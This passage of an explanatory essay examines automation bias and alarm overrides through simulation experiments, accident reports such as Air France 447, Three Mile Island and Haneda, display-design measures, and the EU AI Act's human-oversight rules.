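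People can also remember evidence that they were never shown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in flight scenarios where the automation could mislead them. Afterwards, some pilots recalled confirming signs of an engine fire that the cockpit had never displayed. Mosier and colleagues describe this as remembering cues the pilots expected to see. A pilot's account of why an alarm was convincing is therefore an unreliable record of what the display showed, and the same may be true of an operator's memory that a photograph was completely clean.

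Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in that study. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this correlation does not show that feeling accountable made pilots check more.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on aids that help pilots deal with ice on an aircraft. Pilots made better decisions with an aid than without one when its information was right. They made worse decisions when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the aid even though they could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. However,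 in their own spacecraft simulation, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found automation bias regardless of how much of the work the aid did.

### What people learn from a failure

Reichenbach and colleagues also tested how experience changes trust and checking. Half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the experiment, and half did not. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end.

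One early mistake sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the mistake also checked more, even after their trust had recovered. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, they looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Among all 88 students, 5% of those who had seen a mistake accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20% of those who had not.

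Students' stated trust rose as the aid kept working, but their checking did not fall significantly over the two hours. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses accepted the final mistake about as often as those who had seen five. These results are further evidence that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour, and they only partly support the idea that people gradually become complacent as an aid keeps succeeding. Checking might have declined over a longer period, since operators at work may see hundreds of correct diagnoses between failures.

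Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had earlier used failures of a diagnostic aid to train participants. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report that 21% of participants in that experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail during training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

Experiencing one kind of failure can make people more careful about that kind alone. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave some of their 24 participants training in which the system failed to raise an alarm, and told the others only that failures were possible. Those who had experienced missed alarms later watched more carefully for faults when no alarm sounded, and missed fewer of them. But they did not check the system's diagnoses any more carefully than the others did, and they accepted wrong ones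 just as readily.

Instructions to operators have weaker effects. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the cockpit aid. Those told they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen did not help either. Students who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed fewer, an average of 2.59. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate".

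Telling people to verify may fail because they can comply by glancing at a gauge without thinking about the reading, as some students in the spacecraft simulation seem to have done. The chatbot in the 2026 drone study may have led to similarly superficial checks.

In the cockpit and spacecraft simulations, the instruments could always reveal a wrong instruction or diagnosis, so checking more carefully could only help. On the factory line, an operator who has seen several false alarms may also learn to check every photograph carefully, but will then override more of the alarms for cracks that the camera cannot show. If people learn as narrowly from failures as the missed-alarm training suggests, seeing the detector's mistakes will not teach the operator that the camera can miss cracks. To learn that, the operator would have to see a clean photograph of a part that a later test found to be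 cracked.

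## Accidents in which correct warnings were discounted

After an accident, investigators can usually establish whether a warning was correct. They also try to reconstruct what else the operators could see or hear, so their reports can link what operators were shown to how they responded. At Three Mile Island, on Air France flight 447 and at Tokyo's Haneda airport, people failed to act on correct warnings. At a school near Baltimore, staff correctly cancelled a false alarm, but armed police came anyway.

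### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large for the wing to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes. The speed readings became incorrect, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling it. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. A stall warning sounded briefly, then began again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54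 seconds, with a chirping noise and a synthetic voice repeating "stall". Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust but kept the nose high, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four minutes later.

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, which the A330 did not display to its pilots, so they could not see the measurement that triggered the alarm. A red and black strip on the speed scale normally marks the speed at which the warning will sound. That strip had disappeared because the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. A general warning light came on, but the same light accompanies many other emergencies.

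A prominent display, the flight director, seemed to contradict the warning. Its crossbars show the pilot where to point the nose. They vanished when the airspeed readings became inconsistent, then reappeared four seconds before the continuous warning, in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and indicated that the nose should go slightly up. The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them. Since the bars had disappeared and returned without any action by the crew, he could reasonably have assumed they were valid whenever they were visible.

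He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous warning began, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced the thrust to idle. Several cues could have supported this belief or made a stall seem unlikely, but none was good evidence against a stall.

| Cue in the cockpit | Why it did not count against a stall |
|---|---|
| **Flight director bars indicating nose up** | The bars showed how to reach a set rate of climb, whether or not the aircraft was stalling. |
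| **Shaking of the aircraft (buffet)** | Training linked buffet to excessive speed as well as to stalls, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. |
| **An arrow indicating acceleration** | The arrow depended on airspeed readings that the crew could not trust. |
| **No strip on the speed scale** | The strip disappears when the computers cannot calculate the stall-warning speed. |
| **The warning stopping** | The computers discard angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and the warning stops without them. |

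The warning's silence was especially misleading. Later in the fall, the angle of attack was about 40 degrees, but the measured speed was often so low that the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. To anyone judging by the sound, lowering the nose seemed to cause a stall and raising it seemed to end the stall.

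This design flaw probably did not decide the outcome. BEA thought that by the time the warning became intermittent, only a very determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered. But the flaw made things harder for the captain, who returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and heard the warning repeatedly start and stop.

BEA lists the missing visual confirmation and the flight director among several factors that could explain why the crew disregarded the stall warning. Others include too little training in recognising stalls and the brief early warnings, which could have seemed spurious. The crew may also never have recognised the warning as a stall warning, in which case they did not weigh it against the flight director and reject it. A different alert, for leaving the selected altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before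 the continuous stall warning.

BEA's review of earlier flights on which airspeed readings had failed provides better evidence that crews doubted this kind of warning. Those crews had tended to treat brief stall warnings as spurious. Turbulence at cruising altitude can momentarily push the angle of attack past the alarm's threshold, which correctly triggers the warning, but the flight remains safe as long as the pilots maintain speed, pitch and thrust. Crews can therefore learn from correct warnings that they need not react.

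### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The *Report Of The President's Commission* on the accident found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

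The light showed only whether the valve had been sent a signal, so it looked the same whether the valve had obeyed or stuck. Operators who thought it showed the valve's position had what looked like direct evidence against a leak.

The correct warning in this case came from several readings rather than a single alarm. According to BTW Media, the pipe that drained the valve was hotter than normal, coolant pressure was falling, radiation was rising in the containment building, and water was collecting in its sump. The operators nevertheless reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. They stopped the leak about two hours and 22 minutes after it began by closing a second valve on the same line.

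The operators had some reason to discount the hot pipe. A pipe stays hot for a while after a relief valve opens and closes normally, and operators testified that this one often ran hot because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident. The temperature was therefore weaker evidence of a stuck valve than it would have been at a plant without a leak.

Like the weak motor readings described earlier, the four signs were much stronger evidence together than separately. If they were independent and each was three times as likely with the valve open as with it shut, they would have raised the probability of a stuck valve from about 1% to 45%. That would easily have justified closing the second valve, which was a small step compared with the harm of losing coolant. But the operators had to combine the signs themselves, because no instrument showed the valve's actual position or how much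 coolant was left.

The Commission concluded that the operators failed to recognise the state of the plant partly because of equipment failures and partly because their training had not prepared them for these events. Any one warning was also hard to notice in the control room. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit there.

### Tokyo Haneda

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 struck a Japan Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway while the airliner was landing at Haneda. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died, and all 379 on the airliner escaped. The tower had told the Coast Guard crew to taxi to the stopping point before the runway, but the crew took this as permission to enter the runway.

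An automated system detected the danger, and its alert was active from 17:46:20 to 17:47:28, according to the system log cited in the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024). The runway turned yellow on the controllers' screens, and the labels of the two aircraft changed colour. The alert made no sound, although a similar system at New Chitose, the airliner's departure airport, had used sounds for different levels of danger since 2013.

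The controller responsible for the runway did not notice whether an alert was on the screen. The ground controller and the coordinator did not recall seeing one. All three had a low opinion of the system. FlightGlobal reports that tower controllers found it "difficult to rely on" because of its nuisance warnings and did not normally expect to act on an alert even if they saw one.

The system's design partly caused the false warnings. To be safe, engineers had allowed for errors in measuring the aircraft's positions, so the system could warn of a conflict when only one aircraft was on the runway. It could also warn when two aircraft were sharing the runway normally and safely. The controllers had no rules for responding to an alert, no formal training on the system and no material explaining how it worked.

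Unlike the light at Three Mile Island, the display at Haneda could have confirmed the warning. A controller at the radar approach facility saw on a screen of the airport surface that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway. The approach controller expected the airliner to abandon its landing and asked the tower what was happening to the airliner. The runway controller heard the question but still did not recognise the danger. The runway controller was responsible for five aircraft, was checking on two others, and had just declined a request to shorten the gaps between arrivals.

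The controllers had discounted the whole system long before that evening, after many nuisance alerts, and by their own accounts none of them made a decision about this one. This differs from an override in which the operator examines a photograph and clears a cracked part. More convincing evidence beside the alert would have helped only if something had first made the controllers look at it.

The Japan Transport Safety Board has not yet decided how far the alert system contributed. Its second interim report, *航空事故調査について（第２回経過報告）* (2025), draws a parallel with a near-collision between two airliners off the Japanese coast in 2001. Controllers then had a different conflict alert, but they too had no rules for responding to it, and nobody had taught them that it might not always work as designed. The board is examining whether Japan's aviation authority had an effective way to collect controllers'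 complaints and improve the system after introducing it.

The transport ministry added a sound to the alert in October 2024 and began work on a separate alarm for imminent danger, according to MLIT's *羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会 中間取りまとめで提言された対策の進捗状況一覧*. Adding a sound makes an alert harder to miss without making it correct more often.

### A justified override in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a system that searches images from school security cameras for guns, raised an alarm about a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of crisps and no gun.

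According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), trained safety staff review every such alert and either validate or cancel it. Nobody should act on a cancelled alert. Particle News, citing the school district's records, says that this alert came at 7:04 in the evening and staff had cancelled it by 7:06, but the principal reported it at 7:17. AFRO reports that the principal told the school's police officer, who called the county police. Officers handcuffed the student at gunpoint.

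The staff had evidence that could contradict the alarm, and they correctly used it to cancel the alarm within about two minutes. The failure came afterwards, because the cancellation did not stop other people from acting on the original alarm. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes police officers doubting the alert once they arrived, but by then they had already treated the student as an armed suspect.

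Omnilert declined to release the image, so it is hard to judge how clearly it showed that the alarm was false. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the student's hand movement had set off the alarm. Many news reports had said that the system mistook the bag for a gun. The inspector general also found no sign of bias and called for more training with the technology.

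### Limits of accident reports as evidence

Accident investigators know from the start that a warning was correct, which can make the operators' mistake look more obvious than it was. On the evening of the Haneda collision, the runway on the controllers' screen turned the same yellow as it did for false alerts. How unreasonable it was to ignore the alert depends partly on what share of the system's alerts were correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV). The Japan Transport Safety Board describes the controllers' impressions of the system but gives no count of its correct and false alerts.

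Accidents also tend to have several causes, and investigators cannot repeat the event with one of them removed. They cannot test whether the crew of Air France 447 would have responded to the stall warning with an angle-of-attack display, or with the flight director switched off. BEA was suitably cautious about the missing display. It argued that only a direct reading of the angle of attack would let crews identify a stall quickly, but it asked regulators only to evaluate whether to require such a display.

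Even what an operator saw can be uncertain. The flight recorder on Air France 447 did not store the position of the flight director bars or the readings on the display of the right-hand pilot, who was flying. BEA had to reconstruct them, and it repeated an earlier request for cameras that record the instrument panel. Interviews with survivors can't fully replace such recordings. The Haneda controllers said they did not recall an alert, which could mean that they never looked at it or that they saw it and forgot it. Memory can also add evidence, as it did for the airline pilots who remembered engine-fire signs that their cockpit had never displayed.

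Accident reports are more reliable about equipment than about what people were thinking. Engineers can test whether a light shows a valve's actual position or only the signal sent to it, and whether a stall warning stops below 60 knots. These tests can show how a display could mislead operators, even if nobody can be sure how much it influenced a particular crew.

The most serious gap in this evidence is that it includes no count of correct overrides. When an operator dismisses a false alarm, there is no accident to investigate. The Kenwood cancellation became public only because the police came anyway.

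This gap can make a useful display look dangerous. Suppose two displays each accompany 1,000 alarms, of which ten are correct. With display A, operators override 940 of the 990 false alarms and two of the ten correct ones. With display B, they override 500 of the false alarms and one of the correct ones. If every missed fault causes an accident, investigators will write two reports about display A and one about display B, so A will seem twice as dangerous. But A prevents 440 more needless responses than B, and accident reports don't record those. Display A is worse only if a missed fault is more than 440 times as bad as a needless response.

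Events that began like an accident but ended well can fill part of this gap. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve also stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse, describes the start of the event as almost identical to that of the Three Mile Island accident. His crew took about 20 minutes to work out what was wrong and stop the leak. Comparing the two crews could help explain why one recognised the open valve so much sooner, but with only two events it would be hard to separate the effect of the displays from other differences between the plants.

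## Designing and testing the evidence

Designers can avoid misleading displays like the valve light at Three Mile Island by starting from the measurement that sets off the alarm. On the factory line, that measurement is an ultrasonic echo, but the operator has been judging the detector by photographs.

### Data from the right sensor and moment

The display should show the echo from the moment the alarm sounded. A live reading may look normal by the time the operator looks at it, especially if the fault is intermittent, so the software should save the trace from just before the alarm to just after it.

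The evidence for this measure is mixed. In Pritchett's 45-person experiment, people accepted an unintuitive alarm sooner when the map showed the alarm's own rule, but when Pritchett and Fleming changed pilots' traffic displays, compliance did not change significantly. Neither experiment compared data from the triggering sensor with a picture from a sensor that could not detect the fault.

However, any noise that sets off the detector will also appear in its trace, so the photograph is still worth showing. It can reveal surface cracks and harmless causes of the alarm. Operators also need to know whether the sensor is working. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied how faulty instruments and displays affect plant staff, and its current display guidelines advise on how to help staff detect such faults.

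### The threshold and a normal comparison

An ultrasonic trace means little to an operator who doesn't know what the trace of a defect-free part looks like. The display can mark the trigger level on the trace and show traces from defect-free parts beside it. If defect-free parts usually give echoes of 10 to 35 units and the detector triggers at 40, the operator has more reason to doubt an alarm from an echo of 42 than one from an echo of 90.

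Professional operators have asked for this kind of information. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) describes a study of six two-person crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews used three displays: tiles that lit up in fixed positions, a smaller set of tiles with a list of messages, and alarms built into diagrams of the plant. Operators complained that the tiles did not show the trigger levels, the measured values or the order in which alarms had sounded. On the diagrams, they could not tell whether a measurement was too high or too low, which a small arrow would have shown.

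The operators also disliked scrolling through alarms that filled more than one screen, and most stopped scrolling when they were busy. Operators may therefore miss evidence beyond the first screen when they need it most.

These were opinions, but the displays made little difference to measured performance. Every crew detected the problems and handled them effectively. The researchers concluded that all the displays were generally well designed and that operators adapted by looking for information elsewhere. Six crews are too few to rule out a modest effect.

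If a designer compares each alarm with one very clean trace from a sound part, almost every false alarm will look like a real fault, because the sound parts that trigger the detector are the unusual ones. A fairer comparison would include traces from earlier false alarms. In the dog-breed experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw similar photographs accepted more wrong labels as well as more right ones.

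### Stating what the evidence cannot show

A note beside the photograph could correct the overconfident operator's belief about the camera by explaining that it cannot show cracks below the surface and how often that matters. The most useful figure to include is how often the alarm is correct when the photograph looks clean, which is 31% of the time on the factory line. This figure already accounts for the alarm's PPV and the camera's error rates, so the operator does not have to combine them.

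The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), a review of research for its guidelines, concludes that operators need to know how reliable an alarm is and need information that lets them confirm it. By the same logic, they need to know how reliable the confirming information is, though the case for telling them is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. Students in the early experiment by Bliss and colleagues responded to more alarms when they knew how reliable the system was, so people do use such figures. But adding the word "Verify" to Skitka's cockpit display made no difference, which suggests that operators may ignore a note that appears with every alarm, so a note about reliability should appear only when it applies.

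Finding out the figures takes the most work, because engineers have to establish the true condition of many parts. If they cut open 20 cracked parts and find that the camera had shown 12 of the cracks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 370 cracks, which could take years to collect. Meanwhile, engineers can still state that the camera cannot see 4 mm into metal, because that physical limit is known without statistics.

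### A second test

A warning that the photograph cannot settle the question is more useful if the operator can order a test that can, such as an ultrasonic scan from another angle. Offering such a test has the strongest experimental support of any measure, because being able to check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the simulated chemical plant. Manzey and colleagues recommend combining easy checks with a moderate workload. But their check was always right, so the results may not apply to a test that misses some faults.

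The number of second scans needed to find each crack depends heavily on the PPV. Suppose that a second scan detects 95% of cracks, and the operator orders one for each of the 650 alarms with a clean photograph. The scans would find 190 of the 200 cracks, or one crack for every 3.4 scans. With the original detector, whose PPV was 2%, finding each crack would take about 120 scans. The second scan should differ from the original one, because the same probe at the same angle may repeat the same error.

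### Who may override, and on what grounds

An employer could let operators override an alarm only when they can see a harmless cause at the flagged spot, such as the snake on the railway, or when a test that can detect that kind of fault finds nothing. A photograph showing no fault would then justify an override only if photographs nearly always show that kind of fault. Operators could record their reason for each override so engineers could later check which reasons were reliable.

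A written rule may not change much on its own. Students in Skitka's study followed nearly as many wrong instructions when they had to verify them as when verification was optional. Software could enforce the rule by preventing the operator from clearing a part until the scan result arrives. This would delay the operator even when an alarm was obviously false, and busy staff might look for ways around it.

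Requiring a second person to approve an override helps less if both people see the same evidence. Suppose each of them would wrongly clear 40% of cracked parts. If their errors were independent, both would clear only 16% of them. But if both clear every part with a clean photograph, they would both clear the same 40%. The second person should therefore have different evidence, such as the ultrasonic trace.

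### When operators should not be left to judge

For alarms that nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response if the PPV is above 0.5, because people follow nearly all such alarms anyway. If the PPV is lower and misses are much more serious than false alarms, they recommend requiring operators to respond every time. They report that most chemical plant control rooms already do this. If the alarm's silence is unreliable, they also recommend requiring operators to monitor the raw data.

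The PPV cutoff of 0.5 is right only if a missed fault and a needless response are equally bad. If a needless shutdown is four times as bad as a missed fault, for example, responding is worthwhile only when the PPV is above 0.8. Binding orders can also do harm. At a PPV of 0.3, responding to 100 alarms prevents 30 misses but causes 70 needless responses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless response.

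When operators have some evidence, an employer should also count the false alarms they would catch. Let q be the share of false alarms that operators override, and m the share of correct alarms that they override. Letting them decide is better than making them obey every alarm if

q ÷ m > (PPV × C_miss) ÷ ((1 − PPV) × C_FA)

An operator who clears every flagged part with a clean photograph overrides 90% of false alarms (q) and 40% of correct ones (m), so q ÷ m is 2.25. If the PPV is 50% and a miss is ten times as bad as a needless inspection, this ratio would have to be above 10 for the operator to do better than a binding order to inspect every flagged part, so the binding order is better. With the original PPV of 2%, the ratio only has to be above 0.2, and the same operator using the same photographs does much better than a binding order would.

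Binding orders are also easier to justify when the response is mild and reversible. If the alarm is false, setting a metal part aside for another scan does little harm, but sending armed police to a school, as happened at Kenwood High School, can do a lot. Operators also don't always follow binding orders. Airline pilots, for example, often fail to follow their collision-avoidance system's commands.

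### Nuclear and process-industry standards

The main US guidance on nuclear control-room displays is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). The commission's page for the document lists Revision 3, from 2020, as the latest version. It includes guidelines that the commission's staff use to review alarm system designs.

The simulator study with six crews tested guidelines from an earlier version. One was that alarm processing, such as filtering out unimportant alarms, should not be so complex that operators struggle to judge what an alarm means or whether it is valid. Another was that operators should be able to move quickly from an alarm to its details. The operators' comments supported both. Ten of the 12 operators preferred that the system hide less important alarms rather than display them on a separate screen. But they still wanted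 to be able to call up the hidden alarms, partly to check whether other alarms were valid.

Filtering can remove evidence as well as distractions. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues describe Sanquist and Fujita's study of an advanced display that removed 80% of alarms. Operators using it took more actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. The display also used colour coding, so filtering may not have been the only cause.

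The International Society of Automation publishes the ISA-18.2 series on alarm management for the process industries, which include chemical production. The series includes a technical report (ISA, 2015). The City of Tulsa has its own standard, with a section on the cause of an alarm, how to confirm it and what the operator should do. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls for a documented review of the basis for new and existing alarms, and warns that computers have made it very easy to add too many. When engineers write down how to confirm each alarm, they could also record which faults the available evidence cannot show.

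### The EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include AI safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots. An AI that inspects metal parts would not necessarily count as high-risk.

The law's oversight requirements, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oblige providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not specify what evidence an alarm must show, and it does not mention the opposite error of rejecting a correct output because the evidence looks normal. Still, a provider could reasonably treat a camera's inability to show certain faults as a limitation that operators need to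 understand.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overrides only "as appropriate and proportionate", which may leave room for some workplaces to order operators to obey every alarm. The law is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some policing, migration, border and asylum uses.

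Organisations that use high-risk systems also have a duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. An operator's workload, for example, depends largely on the employer.

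These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. AI in machinery will come under separate machinery rules, which must offer a consistent level of protection.

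Providers also lack detailed standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

### Reporting what the fault turned out to be

Whatever the rules, operators can learn from their overrides only if somebody later tells them what was wrong with the part. Engineers should test a random sample of the parts that operators clear as well as those they reject, because the missed cracks are in the cleared parts. If an operator clears 650 parts with clean photographs, testing 50 of them would reveal about 15 cracks. The operator could then see each clean photograph beside an image of the crack it did not show.

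The support for this measure is indirect. Seeing an aid fail made students in the spacecraft simulation check it more carefully, but people seem to learn mainly about the kinds of failure they see, so the examples should include hidden faults as well as false alarms. The measure also requires extra tests, and engineers may have to destroy some parts. Operators may become too cautious if managers use the results to assign blame.

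*NUREG-0711, Rev. 3*, by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, lists a review of operating experience among the 12 elements of a human-factors programme for nuclear plants. A similar review of overrides would give designers the figures they need for the notes beside the photographs.

### How to test a display

A test of displayed evidence should include both correct and false alarms, and some of each should come with evidence that seems to show a fault and some with evidence that does not. Researchers should count overrides separately in each of these four groups. They need to know the true condition of every part from a test independent of the alarm and the display. They should also include parts that trigger no alarm, so that faults are as rare in the test as they are at work.

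A test with realistic rates needs many alarms. With a PPV of 0.1 and a camera that shows 60% of cracks, only 40 alarms in 1,000 are correct but come with a photograph that shows no crack. Measuring how often operators override these alarms to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 of them, or 2,500 alarms in total. The test needs even more if each operator tends to make the same decision every time. Adding faults would shorten the test, but it would also raise the PPV and so change how operators respond. Another option is to insert simulated faults into normal work over several months, as airports do with simulated explosives.

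The workload should also be realistic. Stanton and colleagues had 45 people pick out target messages from a scrolling list while doing another task. They were less accurate when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds. The share of messages that were targets (2%, 6% or 10%) made no significant difference, but each group had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

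The nuclear simulator study also used professional operators, a wide range of events and no deliberately bad displays. It varied the type of display separately from the amount of filtering. An earlier study by Baker and colleagues had changed both together, so nobody could tell which had affected the results.

Researchers should record how long the operator takes to decide, whether they look at the evidence, and whether they order another test. In *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, Rieger, Koob and colleagues used a drift diffusion model, which assumes that evidence builds up gradually until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. They found effects that standard analyses would probably miss. In a display test, such a model could help distinguish operators inclined to override before they look from those who change their minds because of the photograph.

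### When accuracy hides a problem

The table gives invented results for two displays, each tested with the same 1,000 alarms. The new display shows the same photographs as the old one, but makes them larger and more prominent.

| Type of alarm | Number of alarms | Overrides with old display | Overrides with new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, photograph shows a crack** | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| **Correct, photograph shows nothing** | 40 | 16 | 34 |
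| **False, photograph seems to show a crack** | 90 | 27 | 18 |
| **False, photograph shows nothing** | 810 | 486 | 729 |

The share of correct decisions rises from 59% with the old display to 81% with the new one, because operators override 234 more false alarms. But they also override 15 more correct alarms (37 instead of 22), so the new display is worse overall if a missed crack is more than 15.6 times as bad as a needless inspection.

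The additional missed cracks all come from the 40 correct alarms with clean photographs, so a test that used only visible cracks would not reveal them. It would suggest that the new display reduced mistaken overrides from six to three. The designer could keep the larger photographs but require a second scan whenever the echo comes from below the surface.
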